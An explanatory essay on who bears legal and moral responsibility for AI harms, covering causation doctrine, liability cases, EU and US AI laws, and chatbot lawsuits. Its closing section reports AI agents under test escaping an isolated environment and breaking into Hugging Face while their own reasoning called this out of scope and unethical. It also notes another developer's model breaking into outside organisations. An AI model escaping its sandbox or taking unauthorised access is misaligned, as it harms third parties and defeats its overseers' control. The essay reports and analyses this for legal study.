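The argument from insignificance applies to letters and votes too, and voters have other concerns. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" is probably unfair, since a voter who can't pay the rent may put the cost of living first, particularly if neither candidate has said anything about AI. But people who really think extinction is likely have a strong reason to find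 out where the candidates stand.

This duty is fairly light and compatible with using AI. A shopkeeper who opens on Sundays because the shop next door does can sincerely support a law that would close both on Sundays. Likewise, the subscriber can keep using the assistant and vote for someone who would make its developer slow down.

### What the public thinks

Two polls from the last week of September 2026 asked random samples of American adults about the race.

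| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, margin of error 2.9 points | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? (paraphrased) | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, margin of error 3.5 points | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
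| Quinnipiac, same poll | Same | Which of four options is closest to what AI companies should do? (paraphrased) | Stop until someone can evaluate safety 30%, slow down 47% |

Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) say AI is developing too fast, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The day before Quinnipiac published its results, Trump announced an agreement under which the companies would adopt safety measures voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

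Wording affects such results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five high-quality surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when they can, though negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. People can also worry about something they don't expect to happen, which helps explain how 73% can worry about human survival in one poll when 27% think extinction likely in another. The polls seldom make people choose between things they want. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, but according to Claims Journal, nobody knows how they would rank this against safety. A Fox News poll posed something like that choice, and eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advances that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. The same voters split almost evenly over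 whether the industry (28%), the states (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee AI.

People mostly blame companies when something goes wrong. YouGov asked the British public about AI systems that had broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing. Most respondents (56%) said the company that built and deployed the system bore the most responsibility, while 14% chose individual researchers and engineers, 8% the government and 7% the company whose computers the AI broke into. These incidents happened in a developer's own tests, so there was no customer to blame, and the answers might be quite different for a fake video that a user made on purpose. The Quinnipiac poll suggests that people have such cases in mind, since 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

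Opinion polls make it hard for a developer to claim that the public has agreed to the risk. Widespread use doesn't prove agreement either. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about the future. If the view that companies should slow down becomes a clear social norm, researchers may find it harder to excuse their work by saying that someone else would do it.

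But a poll can't establish who caused a harm or whether the race is wrong. The 64% who think AI is moving too fast could be mistaken, as could the 8% who think it is moving too slowly.

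## How the law divides harm among many causes

Courts often have to decide who caused a harm and who must pay for it. Judges usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, but badly when more people contribute than were needed to cause the harm.

Suppose that three factories each release 5 units of a poison into a river, and that 10 units are enough to kill a swimmer. The river contains 15 units and the swimmer dies. Without the first factory it would have contained 10, and the swimmer would have died anyway. The same is true of the second factory and the third. By the but-for test none of them caused the death, which is absurd, because there was no other poison in the water. (Parfit's two gunmen would escape in the same way.)

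### Sets of causes

Legal philosophers repaired the test by looking at sets of causes. Hart and his colleague Tony Honoré proposed an early version, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed the modern one, called NESS for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under NESS, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without the act.

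The first two factories together released 10 units, enough to kill. Without the first factory, that pair would have released only 5, which is not enough. The first factory is therefore a cause, and because the same reasoning works for any pair, so are the other two. Many American courts reach the same result less formally, by asking whether each contribution was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

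A fourth factory that released a single unit is harder to classify. Two of the big factories kill the swimmer without its help, and one big factory plus the small one releases only 6 units, which is too few. But a set could also include just 4 of the second factory's 5 units, since those 4 were in the river too. That set contains 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 units, and the small factory's unit is necessary to reach the lethal dose. On this reading, almost any trace of poison counts as a cause.

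Under the NESS test, the researcher, the investor and perhaps even the subscriber could therefore all be causes of the same AI disaster. Courts do not make all of them pay, because a victim usually must also show that the defendant was careless, owed the victim some duty and could have foreseen this kind of harm.

### When nobody can tell who did it

Everyone knows what each factory put in the river. In other cases only one person caused the injury and nobody can find out which.

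On 20 November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting with Harold Tice and Ernest Simonson. According to FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary*, Summers walked up a hill ahead of the other two, who could both see him and had loaded their shotguns with the same size of birdshot. Tice flushed a quail, both men fired in Summers's direction, and shot hit him in the right eye and face. Both men had been careless, but Summers could show only a 50% chance for each man that his shot had injured the eye, and a civil claim normally requires more than 50%.

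In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward Summers, who was hit but couldn't prove whose pellet had injured him. The Supreme Court of California thought it unfair for both men to go free for that reason, so it required each to prove that he had not fired the shot. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury. Lawyers call this alternative liability. It would suit a case in which a criminal had used one of two AI models, whose developers had skipped the same basic test, and had then deleted the records, but not a case with forty possible models, most of whose developers were not in court.

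Judith Sindell developed tumours as a young woman and alleged that the cause was DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she could not identify the one that had made her mother's pills. A trial court dismissed her claim. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California revived it by four votes to three. The court held that if she sued companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay damages in proportion to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made those pills.

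Over many cases, market-share liability makes a company pay for roughly the harm it caused, though the result looks arbitrary in a single case. Suppose 1,000 women each suffer a loss of 1 million dollars, and one company sold 30% of the pills. It probably injured about 300 of the women. Under market-share liability it pays each of the 1,000 women 300,000 dollars, or 300 million dollars in total, the same as paying its own 300 victims in full.

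Dividing damages by market share works for the pills because they were all equally dangerous, but some AI models are more dangerous than others. A developer with 30% of the subscribers might account for 5% of the danger or 60%, depending on its safeguards, so market share would be a poor basis for dividing damages among developers.

English judges faced a similar difficulty with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed in asbestos dust at different times through the fault of different companies, and doctors could not tell which exposure had started the disease. The Court of Appeal rejected their claims because no worker could show that any one company had probably caused the cancer. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision, holding that it was enough for a company to have materially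 increased the risk. In 2006 the Lords ruled that each company should pay only for its share of the risk, but within months Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma.

The Lords meant *Fairchild* as a narrow exception for cases in which proof is impossible, and later judges have been reluctant to extend it, although it seems to fit a race in which every developer adds some risk by shortening its tests. The decision relaxed only the proof of causation, and every claim still concerned somebody who had already fallen ill.

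### Who pays when one firm is bankrupt

Suppose a court finds three firms at fault for a $1 million loss and assigns 50% of the responsibility to Firm A, 30% to Firm B and 20% to Firm C. If all three can pay, they end up paying $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000. But suppose Firm A is bankrupt and has nothing left.

| | Joint and several liability | Several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A (50%, bankrupt) | 0 | 0 |
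| Firm B (30%) | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Firm C (20%) | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss left with the victim | 0 | $500,000 |

Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the victim bears Firm A's half of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand the full million from any of the firms. If the victim chooses Firm C, it has to pay the million and then recover what it can from Firm B. A common rule divides the missing half in proportion to the remaining shares, so Firm B finally pays

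$$\frac{30}{30+20} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 600{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

Firm C can fairly complain that it pays double its share, but the victim was not responsible for any of the harm, and someone has to bear Firm A's half. American states disagree about who that should be, and some compromise. In California, defendants are jointly liable for losses such as medical bills but only severally liable for pain and suffering.

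Joint liability would give AI developers a reason to care how careful and how solvent their rivals are. A rich developer that had made a small mistake might have to pay the damages owed by a start-up that had made a large one and then collapsed, so it might support a law requiring every developer to carry insurance. It could still avoid paying by not being at fault, because joint liability applies only to firms that are themselves liable for the harm.

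### Helping someone else do wrong

Each defendant discussed so far was itself careless. Suppliers and investors are more often accused of helping someone else do wrong. American courts call this aiding and abetting, and they generally impose liability on people who knowingly give substantial assistance to another's wrong.

The standard example is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch killed Michael Halberstam while burgling his house. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there and did not know about that burglary, but she had helped him turn stolen goods into money. The court held her liable for the death because she knew Welch was committing some sort of property crime, every burglary relied on her help, and violence is a foreseeable result of burglary.

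Forty years later, in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far this reasoning goes. On 1 January 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American anti-terrorism law. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, had recommended its videos, and had done too little to remove them.

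The Court ruled unanimously against the family. The justices accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities, but found that they had not given knowing and substantial help to this attack. The companies had treated ISIS like their billion other users, in a relationship the Court called "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". Someone who gives only slight or distant help must have a more guilty state of mind to be liable, while direct and extraordinary help makes it easier to infer a guilty state of mind. The family also accused Google of sharing advertising money with ISIS but didn't specify how much, and the Court noted that it might have been only $50.

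The justices applied similar reasoning to guns in 2025. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* reports that the court, again unanimously, ruled against Mexico, which had accused seven manufacturers and a distributor of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. In the opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent shop whose lawbreaking it fails to prevent.

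Copyright law has become stricter still about what a victim must prove. Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. A jury awarded 1 billion dollars, but on 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a company is now liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended the infringement, and knowing that some customers will break the law isn't enough to prove intent. The victim must show that the company encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

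Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, thinks the majority seems to have rejected an older test, under which a party was liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had narrowed the law for no good reason. They thought other theories of liability, including aiding and abetting, should have stayed available.

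### Suppliers and funders who treat everyone alike

A company that sells chips to every AI developer on the same terms looks a lot like Twitter or Cox. It may learn from the news that one customer has cut its tests from twelve weeks to two, but it has given that customer no special help, and it charges the same price per chip however long the tests last. A fund that buys every share in an index is even further removed from the harm, since most of its money goes to the shareholders it buys from.

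Victims would also have to name a particular wrong. In the Twitter case, the Court required that a defendant have helped with the act that caused the injury, not just with a broader "enterprise". Victims therefore could not sue a supplier for aiding the AI race, but they could sue it for aiding a specific act, such as the careless release of one model, if they could prove that the release was a legal wrong and that the supplier knowingly gave it real help.

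An investor who sits on the board, reads that the model failed its tests and demands its release anyway is in a much weaker legal position than the fund. So is a supplier that departs from its normal practice. The Court mentioned a morphine distributor that had mailed a customer far more than normal amounts. It also left open the possibility that some goods are so dangerous that just selling them to a terrorist group could count as aiding an attack. A court would probably hesitate to treat AI chips this way, because the same chips are used to forecast the weather. It might think differently about a supplier that designed a secret data centre to help one developer avoid a legally required inspection.

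These decisions are limited in scope. One interpreted an anti-terrorism statute and another concerned copyright, and state courts can develop their own rules for ordinary injuries. The decisions also don't protect a developer that was careless itself. But they leave a wide gap between legal and moral responsibility. Under the complicity theories of Kutz and of Lepora and Goodin, what a supplier should have found out would at least matter, whereas American law gives an indifferent supplier little reason to look. The Court suggested one way to close this gap when it said the family's claim might have had more force if some independent duty had required the companies to remove ISIS's content. It observed that legislatures usually create such duties by statute.

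### One emitter among millions

Climate change is a closer precedent for the AI race than crimes with obvious culprits, such as terrorism and burglary, because countless people contribute to it, most of them lawfully.

The environmental group Urgenda sued the Dutch government for doing too little about emissions. The government argued that the Netherlands produces a very small part of the world's greenhouse gases and can't solve the problem alone. It lost in all three courts. In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court based its decision on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which it read as obliging each country to do "its part".

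The judges gave two reasons for rejecting the argument that one country's share is too small to matter. If they accepted it, every country could escape responsibility by pointing to its own small share or to the others' failures. Also, the atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before warming becomes dangerous, so every tonne a country avoids leaves more room, and "no reduction is negligible".

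The first reason applies equally well to AI developers, but the second may not. When the Netherlands cuts its emissions by a tonne of carbon dioxide, that tonne stays out of the air unless someone else emits more. A developer that waits three months may only let a rival finish first. The Dutch case also concerned a government's duty to its own residents, and Urgenda asked for a court order rather than money.

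Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, lives below a glacial lake that is growing as the ice melts. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, which had produced about 0.38% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He asked it to pay 0.38% of the cost of protecting his house from a flood, or roughly 17,000 euros. The first court dismissed the claim. According to the law firm Ashurst, it reasoned that the flood risk would remain even without RWE's emissions. This is the but-for test, which is of little help when a harm has many causes.

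The appeal court in Hamm also dismissed the claim, on 28 May 2025, but for a different reason. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that the judges accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable under German property law, even for damage in Peru. They found that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, and that its government permits did not oblige Lliuya to tolerate a threat to his house. They also rejected the argument that RWE's share of emissions was too small to matter, because RWE was a major emitter when its contribution was compared with other contributions rather than with the total. Lliuya lost because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his property within 30 years at about 1%, which the judges thought too low to count as an imminent threat.

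RWE therefore won the case, although campaigners celebrated the reasoning. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) notes that the remarks about liability are not binding, since the court did not need them to dismiss the claim. They are still interesting for AI, because comparing contributors with each other gives a court a principled way to limit liability. A leading developer is plainly a large contributor, and a subscriber who provides one part in 125 million of a company's revenue plainly isn't, so a court could draw the line somewhere between them.

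In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a non-binding advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. The court found that causation can be established even when many states contribute to the harm, but that it should not be presumed. An injured state can bring a claim against any state that broke its obligations without suing the others. To get compensation, though, it must prove damage and show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between that damage and the breach.

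In the climate opinion, the judges held that the wrong was a state's failure to meet its obligations, not the emissions themselves. A state can therefore be responsible for failing to regulate its companies with due diligence, even if their conduct does not legally count as its own. A state that breaches such an obligation must stop, even if the breach has not yet caused any damage. This could matter for governments that encourage an AI race. But the opinion relied on treaties that states had signed and on decades of measurements, and AI has nothing comparable. A government's general duty to prevent significant harm to other countries might fill part of the gap, though no international court has applied it to the pace of AI development.

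### What a court cannot repair

Tort law, under which people sue for injuries, normally requires an injury that has already happened. In 2007 the House of Lords rejected claims by workers whose lungs had harmless scars from asbestos. The scars proved that the workers had breathed in the dust and faced a higher risk of serious disease, and some were very anxious about it. They lost because neither a risk nor worry about it counts as an injury. People who are afraid of a future AI system would find it even harder to win, since they have no physical evidence that they were exposed to a danger.

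Courts can sometimes act before any damage occurs, as Urgenda's case shows. Lliuya, too, sought a share of the cost of precautions rather than compensation for a flood. But the Hamm judges dismissed his claim because the flood was improbable, and said that even a risk several times higher, but still below 5%, would have been too low. That may be a sensible standard for one house, but a standard based only on probability is inadequate for a disaster that could kill millions, where even a 1% chance is enormous. The Dutch judges were more cautious, holding that a state may have to take preventive measures even when it is uncertain whether the danger will materialise.

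After a catastrophe, the defendant may have too little money to compensate the victims. If a developer worth 40 billion dollars causes a trillion dollars in damage, its victims recover at most 4 cents on the dollar. Joint and several liability helps only a little. If five such developers were all at fault and paid out everything they owned, the victims would still get only 20 cents on the dollar, and limited liability protects the shareholders from having to pay the rest. A bad enough disaster could also leave no working court, or nobody to sue.

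The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risks while they still can. When a small accident reveals the sort of fault that could have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose that one such accident in a thousand would turn into a disaster with a trillion dollars of damage that nobody could pay for. A developer whose model did 10 million dollars' worth of damage would then owe that 10 million plus

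$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 1 \text{ trillion} = 1 \text{ billion dollars}.$$

Punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe, awarded after a smaller accident, would make developers take that risk seriously before the catastrophe happened. But a jury would have to estimate a probability that experts dispute, and the method fails if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first. In the United States, the punitive award would also be 100 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court has said that the Constitution will seldom allow more than nine times. Legislators would probably have to change the law, and they can't override the constitutional limit.

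Compulsory insurance would leave more money for victims, but no insurer can cover a loss larger than its own resources. American law already requires the owners of nuclear reactors to buy insurance and to contribute to a common fund if any of them has an accident. It also caps what they owe in total, so the public bears most of the risk of the worst accidents.

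## How AI law assigns duties along the supply chain

Courts usually act after an injury, but the European Union and a few American states have begun to pass AI laws that give companies duties before anyone is hurt. A company's duties depend mainly on whether it makes a model, builds it into a product or uses it. None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI.

### Three roles in the EU AI Act

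Suppose a developer licenses a language model to a software firm. The firm builds it into a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket uses the program to hire cashiers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the supermarket is a deployer. The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell in the EU.

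The developer must document the model, give the software firm the information it needs to build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, the developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents.

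The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, so the software firm must manage the program's risks, check the quality of its data and design the program so that a person can supervise it. The supermarket must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to supervise the program and keep its records for at least six months.

A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. If the supermarket dropped the program and had a general chatbot rank its applicants, it would probably take on the software firm's duties. A company that retrains somebody else's model can also become the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

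A subscriber who drafts letters to friends is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act gives investors no duties.

In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| Rules | Original date | Date under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model makers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
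| The Commission's power to fine those makers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The supermarket and the software firm therefore have another year to prepare, but the developer does not. (Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

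### Defective software in Europe

Fines under the AI Act don't compensate anyone. An injured person can seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

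If an AI model running a heating controller in a Polish apartment switches off the heating in January and an elderly tenant falls ill, the tenant can sue the controller's manufacturer, and also the model's developer if the model was the defective part. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the tenant can sue the importer. A shop may be liable if it can't name its supplier within a month, and a company may be liable if it substantially modified the controller after its sale. If several of them are liable, the tenant can claim full compensation from any of them.

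Few tenants could explain why a neural network turned off the heating, so courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the tenant only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the illness. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

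A company can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's galloping robot dog might therefore be liable even if nobody was at fault.

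Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A job applicant who suffers discrimination, or a firm that loses profits, has to rely on other laws, which often require proof of fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

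### Safety plans in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally.

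SB 53 lets a developer weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The penalties are also small, at up to 1 million dollars per violation. OpenAI would take in that much in less than 20 minutes if it met its 2026 revenue target of 30 billion dollars. The law probably has more effect by making companies put their plans in writing, so that employees, journalists and courts can compare them with what the companies do.

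New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law lets an injured member of the public sue over a violation.

### No blaming the machine

Another California law, AB 316, deals with the defence that an AI caused the harm on its own, which seems likely to become more common as AI acts with less supervision. Biilmann (2026), in *Natural pacing through human accountability*, complains that reports of AI incidents describe "agents" as the culprits, as if no one had built or run them. He writes that if employees at his company, Netlify, attacked a competitor, even unintentionally, he could hardly just blame the cloud computing platform. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability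 sink", something that absorbs blame so that no person has to bear it.

Under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The victim still has to show that the defendant committed a legal wrong.

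### Washington and the states

Congress could replace these state laws with a national one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. His executive order can't repeal state laws, which remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. Houser noted in September 2026 that a bipartisan federal safety bill had stalled. The agreement Trump announced soon afterwards was voluntary.

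A federal law that imposed real duties would bind every American developer equally. If it only cancelled the states' rules, the public would have to rely on the companies' promises.

### Paying without being at fault

Some reformers want developers to pay for the harm their AI does even if they were careful. Weil proposes that courts treat the training and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, as many American courts treat blasting with dynamite. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a limit of 2 million euros on compensation for death or injury. The Commission instead proposed a milder directive, which it later withdrew.

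Suppose a developer has run every test that a court would consider reasonable. Releasing its model would earn it $20 million and, on average, cause $30 million in damage. If the law makes only careless companies pay, the developer pays nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability, it must pay for the damage however careful it was, so it expects to lose $10 million and holds the model back. Courts then don't have to decide how many weeks of testing are enough. But if users also got $50 million in benefits they didn't pay for, holding the model back would be a mistake, because the total benefits would exceed the damage by $40 million.

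Compulsory insurance would leave more money for victims and could also reward care, because an insurer could charge less to a developer that tests for twelve weeks than to one that tests for two. But the insurer would have to guess how much less to charge, because it has few past accidents to learn from.

Liability can reduce the total risk of an AI disaster even if it slows only the companies a court can reach, which is the usual objection to it. Suppose four developers each add one percentage point to the risk, and the law reaches three of them. If liability halves the risk from those three, the total falls from 4 points to 2.5. The fourth may then win their customers and double its own risk, but the total would still be 3.5. Liability would raise the total only if the fourth developer's risk rose above 2.5 points. That could happen if it took the lead and abandoned testing, so the objection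 is serious, but the existence of a reckless foreign rival isn't enough to make it correct.

Lawmakers can also extend liability rules to cover AI from abroad. The EU directive lets victims sue an importer, and the AI LEAD Act, a bill that two American senators introduced in 2025, would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. Neither method would help much against a foreign government's laboratory.

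Biilmann thinks accountability would set a natural pace without rules about how to build AI, because a company that keeps causing accidents can't stay in business. His example is Cruise, a robotaxi company that collapsed after one of its cars was involved in an accident with a pedestrian. This is a good argument if small accidents come before large ones and somebody makes the company pay for them. Recent lawsuits show how uncertain it is that companies will have to pay.

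### *Garcia* and the company behind the company

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot from Character Technologies. She sued the company that October. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records that she also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as well as Google and its parent, Alphabet. She alleged that the chatbot was defective and that Google had helped to create it. The founders had worked on similar technology at Google before leaving to start the company, and Google rehired them in 2024.

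In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's complaint was about its design, and was not prepared to hold that its output was protected speech. The judge also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component supplier and for aiding and abetting. The ruling left open whether a Florida court had authority over the founders.

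Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that anyone had caused the boy's death. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google or the founders were liable. The ruling still suggests that a backer that helps to build a product faces more legal risk than one that only supplies money.

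### *Raine* and the decision to launch early

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI*, describes the sort of decision that a race encourages. It alleges that OpenAI, facing competition from Google and others, launched GPT-4o in May 2024 with features designed to make users emotionally dependent, and that Altman personally brought the launch forward and bypassed safety protocols.

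The family also sued ten employees and ten investors whose names it did not yet know. The employees allegedly cut the safety testing short or overrode advice to delay. The investors allegedly pressed for an early launch, knowing this would shorten the tests. If the family could identify these people and prove the allegations, people much like the researcher and the investor on the board could be held liable, but the saver and the subscriber would not be.

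OpenAI disputes the claims, saying that the boy's misuse of the platform caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, the company also cited more than 100 crisis prompts, risk factors that existed before he used ChatGPT, and Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. It is doubtful that Section 230 covers text that a company's own model writes.

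In February 2026, a California judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others, over the family's objection, and paused them all until another judge took charge (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July, OpenAI and its backer Microsoft faced about two dozen such suits, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that lawyers expected 50 or more. The San Francisco court had not yet ruled on OpenAI's responsibility when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December.

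Running the company doesn't by itself make Altman liable. American law generally holds executives liable for wrongs they personally direct or take part in, which is why the complaint devotes so much space to his role in the launch. Florida also wants to hold him personally liable, and its Department of Legal Affairs attributes ChatGPT's harms to an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". Wanting to win is not illegal in itself, but evidence of it could help persuade a jury that the company had a reason to cut its tests.

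### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a complaint alleging that OpenAI took a compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, and that the agents attacked on 10 and 11 July. If the allegations are true, OpenAI had a warning, which would make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

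The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which unnamed people argue that the attack could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the Act reaches so far. A broad exemption would leave out the period when a new model's abilities are least understood. That is a reason to amend the Act, because courts have to apply its current text.

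The Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI in October, and also to Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly sales or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). For a company with sales of 30 billion dollars, 3% would be 900 million dollars, none of which would go to Hugging Face.

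The Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face either. The attack came too early to be covered, the agents were running an internal research model, and companies can't claim compensation under the directive.

Under SB 53, OpenAI needed a published plan that covered the internal use of its models. It is less clear whether OpenAI also had to report the attack as a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute that the attack met either condition. The RAISE Act was not yet in force.

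Ordinary computer-crime law may matter more. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face hack. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group wants a court order against further unauthorised access but does not seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

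The nonprofit relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it must still prove knowledge, because the computer-crime law forbids only *knowing* access. The complaint alleges that employees or officers either knew what was happening or were wilfully blind to it. It also cites evidence that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If a human employee had thought this, a court might well have treated the employee's knowledge as the company's. Courts have no settled rule on whether a model's reasoning counts as the company's knowledge, and AB 316 doesn't supply one.

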